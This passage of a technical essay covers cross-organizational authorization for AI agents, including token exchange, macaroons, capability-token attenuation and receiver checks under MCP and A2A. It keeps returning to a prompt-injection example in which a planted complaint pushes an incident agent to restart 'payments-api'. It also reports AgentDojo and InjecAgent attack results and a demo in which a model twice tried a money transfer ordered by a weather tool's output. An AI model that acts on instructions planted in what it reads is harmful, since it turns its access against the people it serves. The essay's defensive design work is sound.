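| What the agent starts with | Any token its own server accepts | Proof that a person signed in, or in some systems a refresh token |
| Who issues the authorization grant | The retailer's authorization server | The identity provider that both companies trust |
| Who issues the access token | The provider's authorization server | The provider's authorization server |
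| Where the retailer can refuse | Before issuing the authorization grant | Before issuing the authorization grant |
| Where the provider can refuse | Before issuing the access token, and when the agent uses it | Before issuing the access token, and when the agent uses it |

The provider can also narrow the request. If the agent asks for both "check-status" and "restart-service", the provider's server can issue a token for only "check-status". An authorization grant is valid for only one receiver, so the agent cannot reuse it at another company further along the chain.

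Cross App Access is better suited to an assistant that helps Maya during the day than to an incident agent that starts at 03:00, when nobody has signed in. The identity provider may let the agent use a refresh token from Maya's last session, but the agent would then act for someone who does not know about the incident. The draft also leaves it to future extensions to define how actor tokens are processed. The provider can identify the calling application and the person it is acting for, but Parecki and colleagues warn that an application's identity is no substitute for the actor's. If one application runs several agents, the provider might not be able to tell them apart.

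*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes tokens that carry the identities of the user and the program, along with the authorization context, between services inside a company. These tokens can contain internal details that a partner should not see. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026), a summary for the software company Duende, describes a proposal to keep the transaction token inside the company and exchange it for an authorization grant that omits those details.

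### Proving possession of a key

Any of the tokens described so far could be a bearer token, which anyone who steals it can use. A receiver can prevent this by requiring *proof of possession*, which NCFED uses when two peers connect. In the version that Parecki and colleagues include, the agent uses a private key to sign a short message containing the method and address of its request. The server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. Whoever later presents the token must sign another message with the same private key, and the provider's server rejects the request if the signature is missing or comes from a different key.

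This protection is optional in both OAuth drafts, and Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that bearer tokens are still the most common access tokens. A server might also ignore the agent's proof and return an ordinary token, so the agent's software should check that the token contains the fingerprint.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) requires a new proof for every request. The receiver sends a random number that is valid for 30 seconds and can be used only once. The agent signs it together with the method, the path and a hash of the request's body. A signature on a request to restart a reporting tool therefore cannot authorize a restart of "payments-api", even if both requests go to the same address. This adds an extra exchange of messages to every request.

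The private key needs protection too, because an agent that can read its own key might reveal it to an attacker. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, Accenture Labs, 2026) proposes keeping keys in a separate "wallet" program that signs messages without showing the key to the model. It also suggests that the wallet give the same answer for every refusal, so an attacker cannot learn its rules by trying different requests.

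A wallet protects an agent's key but doesn't stop the agent from being tricked into using it. If the planted complaint leads the incident agent to request a restart of "payments-api", the wallet will still produce a valid signature. That signature proves that the request came from the agent's key, not that the restart is needed. Reece therefore treats prompt injection as a separate problem.

### Capability tokens and macaroons

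A *capability token* is a signed credential that lists the actions its holder may request and the limits on those actions. It applies Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem across a network. The holder can also pass on part of its authority without asking a central server for a new token.

An influential early design is the *macaroon*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. Suppose the provider gives the retailer a macaroon with the identifier *id*, using a secret key *k* that only the provider knows:

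s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

The retailer can add a restriction, called a *caveat*, such as "only check-status". It uses the old code as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat)

The retailer then passes on the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. The new holder can add another caveat in the same way. It cannot remove the first one, because that would require s₀, which it has no practical way to calculate from s₁. When the macaroon comes back, the provider repeats the calculation from *k* and checks that the codes match and the request satisfies every caveat.

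Macaroons work well when the provider that issues the credential also receives it. Another company cannot check a macaroon without the secret key, and anyone with that key could create new ones. Newer designs often use public-key signatures, which others can check but not forge. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so it needs proof of possession or some other protection against theft.

### Passing on less authority

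*Attenuation* is the rule that delegated authority may be narrowed but never widened. If C(i) is the set of requests that a token permits after *i* hops, the rule is:

C(i+1) ⊆ C(i)

Silverlock's ratchet applies the same rule to the steps of a single task. After two hops, C(2) ⊆ C(1) ⊆ C(0), so the last holder can do only what the original token allowed.

Suppose the provider relaxes its rule against passing permission on. It issues C(0) to the retailer's incident agent, which gives a narrower token to its payments sub-agent. The sub-agent then asks an outside monitoring company's agent to check the service.

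| Token | Holder | Actions on "payments-api" | Further hops allowed | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(0) | Incident agent | "check-status", "restart-service" | 2 | 14:30 |
| C(1) | Payments sub-agent | "check-status", "restart-service" | 1 | 14:20 |
| C(2) | Monitoring agent | "check-status" | 0 | 14:15 |
| Rejected alternative to C(2) | Monitoring agent | "check-status" | 0 | 14:25 |

When the monitoring agent presents C(2), the provider checks each signature back to C(0) and compares each token with its parent. Each token stays within its parent's limits, so C(2) is valid for "check-status" until 14:15. The monitoring agent cannot restart the service or pass the token on.

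The provider must reject the alternative token because the sub-agent set it to expire five minutes after its parent, C(1), which expires at 14:20. Removing an action does not allow the sub-agent to extend the expiry time, even though the remaining action is harmless and the token expires before C(0).

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use a stricter rule. A child token must have the same action and resource as its parent, a budget of calls and an expiry time that are no greater, and strictly fewer hops remaining:

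a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

An AgentCap token covers one action, so the incident agent would need separate tokens for checking and restarting. An Agent Control Protocol token can list several actions, and its holder can drop some of them, as in the table. Each of the protocol's delegated tokens also contains a hash of its parent, which links the tokens in a chain.

Checking that each child token is narrower than its parent doesn't limit what several children can do together. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a traveler gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000, and Atlas gives $1,500 of it to an agent that books flights. If Atlas gave $1,500 to each of its four sub-agents, every token would be narrower than its parent, but together they would permit $6,000 of spending. To enforce the total, a receiver has to keep a shared count, but with four different sellers,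 no single receiver handles all the spending. The payments provider would have the same problem if ten sub-agents were each allowed to restart "payments-api" once, although it could count the restarts itself.

### Tests of two capability systems

AgentCap puts a policy engine between a model and its tools. For each proposed call, the engine makes seven checks before it issues a short-lived token. For example, it checks that the agent holds any other tokens the action depends on, and that the new token would not create a forbidden combination of permissions. It also checks where sensitive inputs came from, and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent read and not in the user's request. If the engine issues a token, a gateway verifies it before the tool runs.

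Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 tasks with planted attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark Sapien's developers also used, and another 1,054 from InjecAgent. They ran each test once with AgentCap and once without it, using two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
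|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

The reductions in successful attacks are large. Task completion fell negligibly on AgentDojo but by 7.6 to 11.9 percentage points on InjecAgent. Without an attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 points. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to change what the model wrote, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others used inputs that the policy did not protect or text that it had not marked as untrusted.

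The researchers based each AgentDojo policy on the benchmark's own tools and user tasks. They froze the policies before testing and included no rules aimed at particular attacks, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a policy that a company writes for tasks it has not seen would probably block more legitimate work.

These results also provide little evidence about delegation between companies. The benchmarks mostly tested AgentCap's policy checks. A separate set of small scenarios tested delegation, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a token or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, so speed should not be a problem. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run systems to future work.

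AgentCap might not stop the planted complaint either. The name "payments-api" would appear in the incident agent's trusted instructions as well as in the complaint, and AgentCap accepts a value that has trusted support. The policy could require the agent to hold a token for "check-status" first, but holding that token does not mean the check found a fault.

Agent Control Protocol adds the agent's history to the decision. It gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the action, the resource, the circumstances and the agent's recent actions. At the standard setting, it approves scores up to 39, sends scores from 40 to 69 for review and denies the rest. Fernandez sent it 500 requests that each scored 35 on their own, low enough to be approved. A version with no memory approved all 500. The full protocol approved two, started sending requests for review after three actions and started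 denying them after 11.

This is good evidence that a receiver needs to remember earlier requests, but a simple limit of two restarts per hour would have had much the same effect. The test included no legitimate bursts of activity, so it doesn't show whether the protocol can distinguish them from attacks.

A smaller demonstration shows that the protocol can also block legitimate actions. Fernandez gave a language model a weather tool whose results contained instructions to transfer money to an attacker. The model tried the transfer twice, and the protocol blocked both attempts. It then blocked a legitimate $50 transfer because the demonstration put all transfers in the same high-risk class. This third denial locked the agent out for 300 seconds. Fernandez explains that a real system would give an ordinary savings account a lower risk class and send the request for review. Still, a similar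 mistake during a checkout outage would block the incident agent when the retailer most needed it.

For requests between organizations, Agent Control Protocol requires a signed agreement between the authorities that vouch for each organization's keys. Recognition is not transitive, so if authority A recognizes B and B recognizes C, A does not automatically recognize C. Fernandez states that none of the protocol's guarantees hold if an attacker replaces the first key the two sides exchange.

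### What existing credentials cannot express

Reece wrote the cross-organizational delegation draft for WIMSE, an IETF working group on identity for programs that run across several systems. It proposes no solution. Instead, it lists ten requirements and argues that no widely deployed mechanism meets them all when agents delegate to one another across company boundaries. The main gaps are:

- **Narrowing at every hop.** Token exchange can record that one party acts for another, but a receiver cannot verify from the token alone that each hop passed on no more authority than it had.
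- **The same person throughout.** A receiver in another company has no general way to check that an agent in the middle of the chain did not replace Maya's name with someone else's.
- **Two permissions at once.** The provider may need to know both that the agent can request this kind of action and that the person or company it acts for is entitled to this particular resource.
- **Checking without a call to the sender.** Asking the retailer's server about every request adds delay, fails when that server is down, and lets the retailer's server track where its agents are active. A check made without asking may miss a recent withdrawal of permission.

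Reece also wants approval requirements to survive delegation and the companies' audit records to fit together into one account.

Some of these requirements matter less to the retailer and the provider than to companies with no existing relationship. Reece wants a receiver to be able to verify a credential without an earlier agreement between the two companies, but the retailer and the provider already have a contract. They might also tolerate a brief outage of the retailer's authorization server, since they need the action only a few times a year. Being unable to check narrowing matters more once the retailer's agent starts passing work to agents at other companies.

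The requirements assume that the agent has no other way to reach the resource. If Maya's copied token is still in the incident agent's settings, the agent can use it instead of its own limited credential. The provider may then verify a delegation chain that is valid but unrelated to the authority the agent used. Reece therefore recommends that a verifier report its result as indeterminate if it cannot rule out other routes.

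Reece, the draft's only named author, maintains software that exercises all ten requirements. Reece therefore has an interest in the list, though that does not make the gaps less real.

### Extending OAuth or adopting capability chains

Many developers want to fill these gaps by extending OAuth. Companies already run OAuth servers, which give each organization an obvious place to refuse a request. According to the IETF's record, identity chaining has strong support and many implementations, including Keycloak 26.5, an open-source identity server.

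Several drafts would improve how OAuth represents agents. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the list of actors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for describing agents that act for people. A related draft, *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026), would carry evidence of earlier delegation into a new exchange. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts transaction tokens without adding a new token type.

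Their status in early December 2026 varies a great deal:

| Subject | Authors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Jones | Published standard since January 2020 |
| Identity chaining | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved; in the queue for publication as of August |
| Cross App Access | Parecki and colleagues | Working group draft; May version expired on November 22 |
| Transaction tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working group has reached consensus; due to go to the IETF's steering group this month |
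| Actor chains | Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft; June version expires on December 17 |
| Actor profile | McGuinness | Individual draft; April version expired on November 1 |
| Identity continuation | McGuinness | Individual draft; June version expires on December 9 |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Raut | Individual draft; May version expired on November 23 |
| Cross-organizational requirements | Reece | Individual draft; August version expires on March 4, 2027 |

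Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, so an expired draft has not necessarily been abandoned. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group alone, and a company that builds on one may find that its partners chose another.

The most serious objection to extending OAuth is that the receiver still depends on other companies' servers to narrow authority correctly. If a bug in the retailer's server gives a sub-agent Maya's full permissions, the token will have a valid signature and look normal to the provider. Prasad and colleagues are trying to make the list of actors verifiable, but a verified list does not prove that each actor received less authority than the one before.

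Capability chains address that weakness because the provider can compare every token with its parent. The difficulty is in deciding what "narrower" means. Expiry times are easy to compare, but permissions can be harder. Permission to restart one copy of "payments-api" might be narrower than permission to restart the service, unless the other copies are already down. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge in a footnote that checking attenuation depends on the domain. The companies in a chain would therefore have to agree on what each action and limit means, and the evaluations of AgentCap and Agent Control Protocol do not test how well independent companies can do this. Subramanian and Sengupta also warn that revoking a token is extremely hard if receivers check it entirely offline.

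Identity chaining with proof of possession seems better for a direct request from the retailer to the provider, because it is close to becoming a standard and lets the provider cap the agent's authority using its own records. Capability chains become more useful when the retailer's agent delegates to agents elsewhere and the provider wants to check each hop. To combine the two approaches, the provider's OAuth server could issue a capability token that defines the actions and limits, which the retailer's agents could narrow but not widen.

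## How the receiver decides again before acting

A valid credential lets the retailer's request reach the payments provider's runbook system, but it does not oblige the provider to run anything. Re-acceptance is the provider's own decision, and it can decide without knowing the retailer's policy because it has its own records of what the retailer may request and its own information about the health of "payments-api".

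### Eight checks in order

The runbook system could check an incoming request in this order:

| Check | What the provider asks | A bad request that only this check would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sender's key | Did the sender sign this with the key on file? | A thief presents a token copied from a log |
| 2. Audience | Is this token for this system? | The agent presents a token for the provider's test system, which uses the same action names |
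| 3. Expiry and replay | Is the request recent and new? | Someone resends a genuine signed request from an hour ago |
| 4. Peer grant | May the retailer ask for this at all? | The retailer's server put an action in the token that the provider never allowed |
| 5. Delegated limits | Does this token permit it? | A sub-agent with a token for "check-status" asks for a restart, which the retailer's grant covers |
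| 6. Local policy | Does the provider allow this now, whoever asks? | The retailer asks for a third restart in an hour |
| 7. Parameters | Are the inputs acceptable? | The request sets a shutdown delay of zero seconds, which would cut off payments in progress |
| 8. Current state | Is the service in a condition to restart? | A settlement batch is running |

The provider refuses at the first failure. It also refuses if a check cannot finish, for example because the policy database is down.

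The first three checks need only the message and a few stored records, so the provider rejects strangers before doing anything complicated. The provider should verify the signature before it records a request as used. Otherwise a stranger could fill that record with junk or use up a number that the retailer was about to send.

The order of the checks also affects what a refusal reveals. If the provider checked the state of "payments-api" first, any merchant could learn when settlement runs by asking for restarts and reading the replies. A2A, the protocol in which Unit 42 demonstrated session smuggling, requires servers to check authorization before any database query that could reveal the existence of something the caller isn't allowed to see. The state check also belongs at the end because its result goes out of date fastest.

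### The overlap of three permissions

Checks 4 to 6 compare the request with three separate permissions. Treat a request as a combination of an action, a service and some inputs. Let G be the set of requests that the peer grant permits, T the set that the token permits, and L the set that local policy permits. The retailer's effective authority is:

E = G ∩ T ∩ L

The provider runs a request only if it is in E, which means that the retailer's token, the provider's grant and the provider's policy must all permit it. The token can narrow what the retailer may do, but it cannot permit anything that the grant or policy does not.

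Suppose the provider also hosts a payment page called "checkout". An engineer has added it to the retailer's grant, but nobody has written a local rule about restarting it at an outside company's request.

| Request | Grant (G) | Token (T) | Local policy (L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart "payments-api" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Run it |
| Restart "checkout" | Yes | Yes | No rule | Refuse |
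| Restart "payments-api" during a change freeze | Yes | Yes | Not now | Refuse or hold |

The restart of "checkout" fails because default deny treats a missing rule as a refusal. The failure may annoy the engineer who added the grant, but it gives the team that owns the payment page a chance to object.

In the third request, nothing about the retailer has changed, but L depends on the time, so E does too. The provider can refuse the request or hold it until the freeze ends. A held request needs a deadline, so that a restart meant for tonight doesn't happen tomorrow afternoon. The provider should also tell the retailer that the request is waiting, because an agent that gets no answer may look for another way to do the restart.

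### When a simple intersection gives the wrong answer

The formula is correct for sets of whole requests, but software usually stores permissions as lists of words, and comparing those lists can give a different answer.

The worst mistake is to compare the fields separately. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig), an IETF standard on naming the target of a token, explains that a token with several scopes and several targets permits every scope at every target. Suppose the retailer's token lists "check-status" and "restart-service", and is good for both "payments-api" and "merchant-reports". The provider's grant permits only two of those four combinations, checking "payments-api" and restarting "merchant-reports", so the correct intersection contains only those two. But if the software compares the actions and then the services, it permits all four, because each action and each service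 in the token appears somewhere in the grant. The retailer can then restart "payments-api", even though the grant pairs each action with the correct service.

Comparing scopes by name can also block permitted actions. A token might contain the scope "operate", which the provider defines to include restarting a service. A search for "restart-service" would find no overlap, so the provider would wrongly refuse the restart. The authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect agents to tools, requires servers to account for broad scopes that imply narrower ones. The provider therefore has to expand each scope into the actions it covers before making the comparison.

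A missing field is dangerous because programs may interpret it differently. If a token has no services field, one program may allow no services and another may allow all of them. Under default deny, the provider should allow none.

Some permissions also come with conditions. The grant might allow a restart only if an engineer approves it, and local policy might allow only two an hour. Both allow the restart, so it is in the intersection, but the provider must keep both conditions. A program that reduces each permission to yes or no loses these conditions and cannot express "hold".

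### Exact commands in x0x

x0x (2026) is a messaging network for AI agents on different machines. Its exec feature lets one agent run a command on another's machine. The developers designed the feature in May 2026, mainly to replace remote logins to their own test servers, which took about four seconds per call to Singapore or Sydney. It is a tool for their operators, so it has not had to cope with strangers or rival companies, but it is a clear example of a receiver that makes up its own mind.

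According to the operator guide for x0x, the receiving machine runs a command only if all of these are true:

1. The signature on the message verifies which agent sent it.
2. The receiver has verified that this agent belongs to the machine it is using.
3. The receiver's own trust records return "Accept" for the sender.
4. The receiver's access list contains that exact pair of agent and machine.
5. The command matches one that the list allows for that pair.
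6. The request is within limits on input size, running time and the number of commands at once.

The second and fourth conditions protect against a stolen key, because a thief who copies an agent's key to another computer would be using it from the wrong machine. These conditions do not help if the thief has taken over the original machine. The third and fourth conditions separate trusting a peer from giving it permission to act, much as NCFED separates consent from grants.

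The command must match an entry on the list word for word. If the list allows `systemctl status x0xd`, the sender cannot change "status" to "stop" or add another word at the end. An entry can leave room only for a whole number from 1 to 999,999 or a simple web path. x0x starts the program directly, without a shell, so a semicolon in an input cannot begin a second command. It still rejects semicolons and similar characters in case an operator writes a careless entry.

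The feature is off unless an operator creates the list and turns it on. If the list contains a syntax error, the whole x0x program will not start. This is stricter than Cedar, which skips a faulty rule and continues. Because a typo can also stop the machine's ordinary messages, x0x includes a command that tests the list beforehand.

Requiring an exact match limits which commands can run, but doesn't ensure that running them is wise. One sample entry in the design prints x0x's configuration file, and files like that sometimes contain secrets. The six conditions also don't cover the target's current state, so an entry that restarts a service would be allowed even during a settlement batch. An operator can add a check of that state by writing a small script on the receiving machine and allowing only that script. The developers recommend the same approach for commands that need more flexible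 inputs.

x0x has no separate token or peer grant. Its access list does the work of both G and L, which is fine when the same people run both machines. At the payments provider, the team that manages merchants and the team that runs "payments-api" would probably each want a list of their own.

### Tokens for one server only

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a *server* offers tools and a *client* inside the agent's program calls them. If the provider offered its runbooks this way, its MCP server would be the receiver. The current revision, dated July 28, 2026, makes authorization optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). A server that lets anyone call its tools can therefore still comply with MCP, so default deny is up to the provider.

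A server that does support authorization has to follow the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, which contains three rules about where a token may be used:

- The client must name the server it wants to reach whenever it asks for a token.
- The server must reject any token that was not meant for it.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another service. If it needs to call one, it gets a separate token.

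Suppose the provider's MCP server broke the third rule and forwarded the retailer's token to the runbook system behind it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists several things that could go wrong. The runbook system might treat the token as already checked by the MCP server. Its log might name the retailer's agent as the caller instead of the MCP server. If the runbook system accepts such tokens, the agent could also call it directly and avoid the MCP server's rate limits.

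These rules are older than the July 2026 revision. By June 2025, the protocol already required clients to name the target server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the revision as a set of clarifications to existing practice. For example, a client must now check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies one.

The client names its target with a *resource indicator* (RFC 8707), a web address that it includes in its token request, such as `https://runbooks.provider.example/retailer`. The authorization server can then put that address, or a name that stands for it, in the token's audience claim. RFC 8707 recommends including the part of the address that identifies the customer, because on a platform shared by many merchants, one merchant might otherwise be able to use a token on another's resources. It also encourages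 clients to name only one target, because if a bearer token is valid at two services, either service can take the token it receives and use it at the other.

A client that asks for a restricted token may not get one. RFC 8707 says only that the authorization server "should" restrict the audience. The IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), an Internet-Draft, notes that some servers may ignore the resource indicator and issue a token that works anywhere, and that the client has no standard way to find out. The receiver therefore has to read the token's audience for itself and refuse a token that has none.

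Getting a separate token for the next service also leaves the confused deputy problem unsolved. In a November 2025 blog post, *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, peteski22 looked at the official MCP servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe. Each used one fixed credential from its configuration to call the service behind it. When several people share such a server, all their requests reach that service with the same credential, so only the MCP server can tell the callers apart. If it fails to apply each caller's limits, everyone gets whatever access the fixed credential allows.

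MCP also lets a client get a token with more permissions. When a token lacks a permission, the server replies with the scopes that the action needs. The client should then ask for a new token with those scopes plus all the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose one permission when it gains another. T can therefore widen during a task, which is the opposite of Silverlock's ratchet. G and L still limit what the wider token can do, so a receiver that relied on the token alone would be much less protected.

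### What A2A leaves to the receiver

MCP calls a tool by name, but an A2A request is a message from one agent to another. A2A version 1.0, released in March 2026, requires a server to authenticate every request and check authorization on every operation. A caller that lists tasks must see only those it has a right to see. Ghumare (2026) adds in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that knowing a task's ID should not be enough to access it. Otherwise, a florist who guessed the task ID of the retailer's restart could cancel it.

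A2A does not define those authorization checks and describes their logic as "implementation-specific". A server may consider the requested skill, the action, the data or the OAuth scopes. It can comply with A2A whether it checks each restart or lets every authenticated merchant do everything.

Checking each restart is also difficult in practice because an A2A request does not name the operation it invokes. Each agent publishes an *Agent Card* that lists its skills and can state which scopes each skill needs, but the request has no standard field for choosing a skill. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity tools for agents, explains that the receiving agent has to infer the operation from the content of the message. Its example is "Restart payments-api in production." The provider can check that this message came from the retailer,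 but comparing it with a grant for "restart-service" requires interpreting the sentence first, usually with a language model.

The provider can wait to decide until its own agent calls the runbook system, because that call names a runbook and a service. AGNTCY's software runs a new policy check at this point on every call. But the caller is now the provider's agent. Unless the runbook system also receives the retailer's identity, it will apply the agent's permissions, which are probably broader than the retailer's. This is how Google's public agent was able to start a restricted one.

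AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension that would let the sender declare the skill, action and resource in a structured field. The receiver could then refuse a bad request on arrival. Because the sender writes the declaration, it may only narrow the sender's existing permissions. The receiver must still check what its agent does. If the retailer declares "check-status" and the message then leads to a restart, the provider should refuse the restart. Nobody has registered the extension yet.

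Some toolkits fill part of the gap. NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit* describes server-side checks of a token's audience and custom scopes, such as `calculator_a2a_execute`. A single "execute" scope is suitable for a calculator but would be far too broad for an agent that can start forty runbooks.

The provider could also avoid the problem by accepting only structured data, which A2A messages can contain, instead of sentences. It could require a runbook name and a service name in fixed fields and read them with ordinary code. The retailer's agent could then no longer explain its request, but that matters little for a restart.

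### The receiver's own copy of the runbook

Even a request that names "restart-service" may not specify what will run. The retailer could send a script with the request or ask the provider to run a copy it already has.

If the retailer sends the script, the provider runs another company's code on its payment systems. A signature would prove who sent the script, but the provider would still have to read it to learn what it does, probably in the middle of an outage. A grant for "restart-service" would also restrict very little, because the retailer could give any script that name.

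With its own copy, the provider can review and test the procedure in advance, and the request only selects it. The name alone leaves one gap. The provider might change the runbook in June so that it also clears a queue of unfinished payments, while the retailer's agent goes on requesting what its engineers understood in May. The request can prevent this by including a *hash*, a short value that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. The provider would then do the following:

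1. Look up "restart-service" in its own catalogue.
2. Calculate the hash of the stored file.
3. Check that it matches both the version the provider currently approves and the one in the request.
4. Run the same data that it has just checked, without reading the file again.

If the provider accepted any hash it recognized without checking its own list of approved versions, the retailer's agent could choose an old version with a known fault. If the provider read the file again in the last step, someone could replace the file between the two reads.

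| | Script from the retailer | Provider's copy, by name | Provider's copy, by name and hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what can run | The retailer | The provider | The provider |
| Can the retailer be sure of the version? | Yes | No | Yes |
| After someone changes the script | The new version runs without the provider's review | The new version runs, perhaps to the retailer's surprise | The provider refuses until the retailer updates its request |

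The refusal in the last column also blocks harmless changes. If the provider fixes a spelling mistake in a comment, the hash changes and the retailer's next restart fails. The provider should announce new versions ahead of time and perhaps accept the previous one for a few days, as long as it was safe. The hash covers only the runbook file, so if the runbook calls another program or reads a settings file, a change there can alter the result without changing the hash.

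Sending the script makes more sense when one team runs both systems and changes its procedures every day, or when the receiver can run the script in an isolated environment that contains nothing valuable. A restart of "payments-api" affects every merchant, so the provider should use its own copy of the script.

### Checking again when the job starts

A receiver often accepts a request before it is ready to carry it out. A2A supports this directly, since a server can return a task to the caller and continue the work in the background. Suppose the restart has to wait behind another job:

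- **14:05.** The request passes all eight checks and joins the queue.
- **14:10.** The provider's database engineers start a change freeze.
- **14:12.** "payments-api" recovers without help.
- **14:15.** The restart reaches the front of the queue.

Every check at 14:05 was correct, but running the job at 14:15 would break the freeze and interrupt a healthy service. The runbook system must therefore check the grant, local policy and the state of the service again just before it starts the job. It does not need to verify the signature again if it has stored the original request safely.

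An access token might last only a minute, so it would expire before almost any queued job runs. The provider can treat the token as proof that the request was valid when it arrived, and give the job a separate deadline, such as 14:20. If the token sets its own time limit on the action, as the capability tokens described earlier do, the job's deadline must be no later than that limit.

A short gap remains between the last check and the restart. Two jobs could both check "payments-api" while no restart is in progress, and then both restart it. To prevent this, the system has to check and reserve the service in a single step, so that the service is already reserved when the second job checks it.

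The sender may also withdraw the request while the job waits. x0x handles this with a *lease*, which the sender's software keeps renewing while it waits for the result. If the renewals stop, the receiver signals the command to stop, then kills it if it is still running a few seconds later. This works well for a command that only reads logs, but killing a restart halfway through could leave "payments-api" switched off. The provider might therefore let a lost lease cancel a queued job but not one that has started.

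### Replays and retries

In a *replay*, someone copies a genuine request and sends it again. The provider should refuse it. In a *retry*, the retailer's agent resends its own request because it got no answer. This is legitimate, but it must not cause a second restart.

A one-time number, like the one in Agent Control Protocol, stops replays but doesn't prevent a harmful retry, because the honest agent gets a new number and signs the request again. If the provider had restarted "payments-api" after the first request but its reply was lost, the second request would take the service down again just as it was coming back.

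An *idempotency key* solves this. It is an identifier for the intended action, and it stays the same however many times the sender asks:

1. The retailer's ordinary code creates a key for this restart and saves it before sending anything.
2. The provider verifies the sender, then looks for that key among the retailer's earlier requests.
3. If the key is new, the provider saves it together with the details of the request, and only then queues the job.
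4. If the key is already there and the details match, the provider returns the status of the first job. If the details differ, it refuses.

The language model should not create the key, because it might give each attempt at the same request a new key, which would defeat the key's purpose. The provider also has to keep each merchant's keys separate, so that another merchant cannot block the retailer's request by using the same key first.

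The hardest case is a crash just after the runbook system sends the restart command, because its records may list the job as started but not finished. Running the job again could restart "payments-api" a second time, but doing nothing could leave it down. The safest course is to check the service's state and, if that does not show whether the restart happened, ask an engineer.

A2A allows but does not require a server to use the ID on each message to detect duplicates. A2A notifications can also arrive more than once, as Ghumare points out, so the retailer's agent should not take a second "restart finished" message to mean that a second restart took place. An idempotency key does not stop two agents from independently restarting the same service, since each will have its own key. To prevent that, the provider needs its hourly limit and its check on the service's state.

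### One policy service or two decisions

A reasonable objection is that the provider repeats a check the retailer has already made. A second set of rules adds work and delay, and gives a legitimate restart more chances to fail. The two sets can also become inconsistent. If the retailer allows three restarts an hour and the provider allows two, the agent will sometimes get a refusal that its own engineers cannot explain.

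This is a good argument against copying the retailer's rules into the provider's system, but the two companies make different decisions. The retailer knows whether its checkout is failing and whether the agent has just read a suspicious complaint, while the provider knows about the settlement batch, the change freeze and the other merchants. Neither could make the other's decision without the other's information, which that company may not want to share. The provider's check also still works if an attacker takes over the retailer's gate.

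One shared policy service can be enough when a single authority runs both systems. Suppose the provider's website team has an agent that restarts services belonging to its platform team. A common service could hold the rules for both teams, see the state of both systems and give one answer. The platform team would still have to do three things:

- Accept only answers that really come from the policy service and apply to this exact request.
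- Make sure that nobody can reach the runbook system without going through it.
- Refuse requests when the policy service is down, or when its answer is too old.

Even with a shared policy, the receiver keeps some checks, because something close to "payments-api" has to confirm that the service is still in a condition to restart. A faulty rule in a shared policy service would also make both teams' checks fail at once. I expect most companies would accept that risk for restarting an internal website but be more careful with a service that moves money.

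If the retailer and the provider used a shared service, one company would have to let the other, or a third party, decide what runs on its machines. They can get most of the benefit if the provider instead publishes its limits and the reasons for its refusals. The retailer can then avoid sending requests that are bound to fail, and the provider still makes its own decisions.

### Harmful requests that fit the rules

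All eight checks can pass even when the restart is a mistake. Suppose the planted complaint arrives when "payments-api" really is slow. The agent signs the request with the right key, the grant and the token cover it, no freeze is in force, and the provider's own monitoring confirms a fault. But the service is slow because it is working through a backlog of payments, and a restart would make it start the backlog again. The provider's rules permit restarting a slow service, so the runbook system restarts it.

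The provider should add a rule about backlogs afterwards, but it cannot write a rule for every such case in advance, and each extra condition makes a legitimate restart slightly more likely to fail. The ordered checks limit the damage to actions that the provider was willing to allow in some circumstances. Sometimes an engineer who knows the service needs to judge whether these are the right circumstances.

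## Human approval of remote actions

An engineer at the payments provider who noticed the backlog would have stopped the restart that all eight automatic checks allowed. It makes sense to ask an engineer first when an action is hard to undo and the right decision may depend on something no rule covers. This applies to restarting "payments-api", because payments in progress may fail and every merchant loses service for a while, but not to calling "check-status". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why Anthropic's coding agent now has a model review most actions instead of asking the user, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

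### Whose engineer should decide

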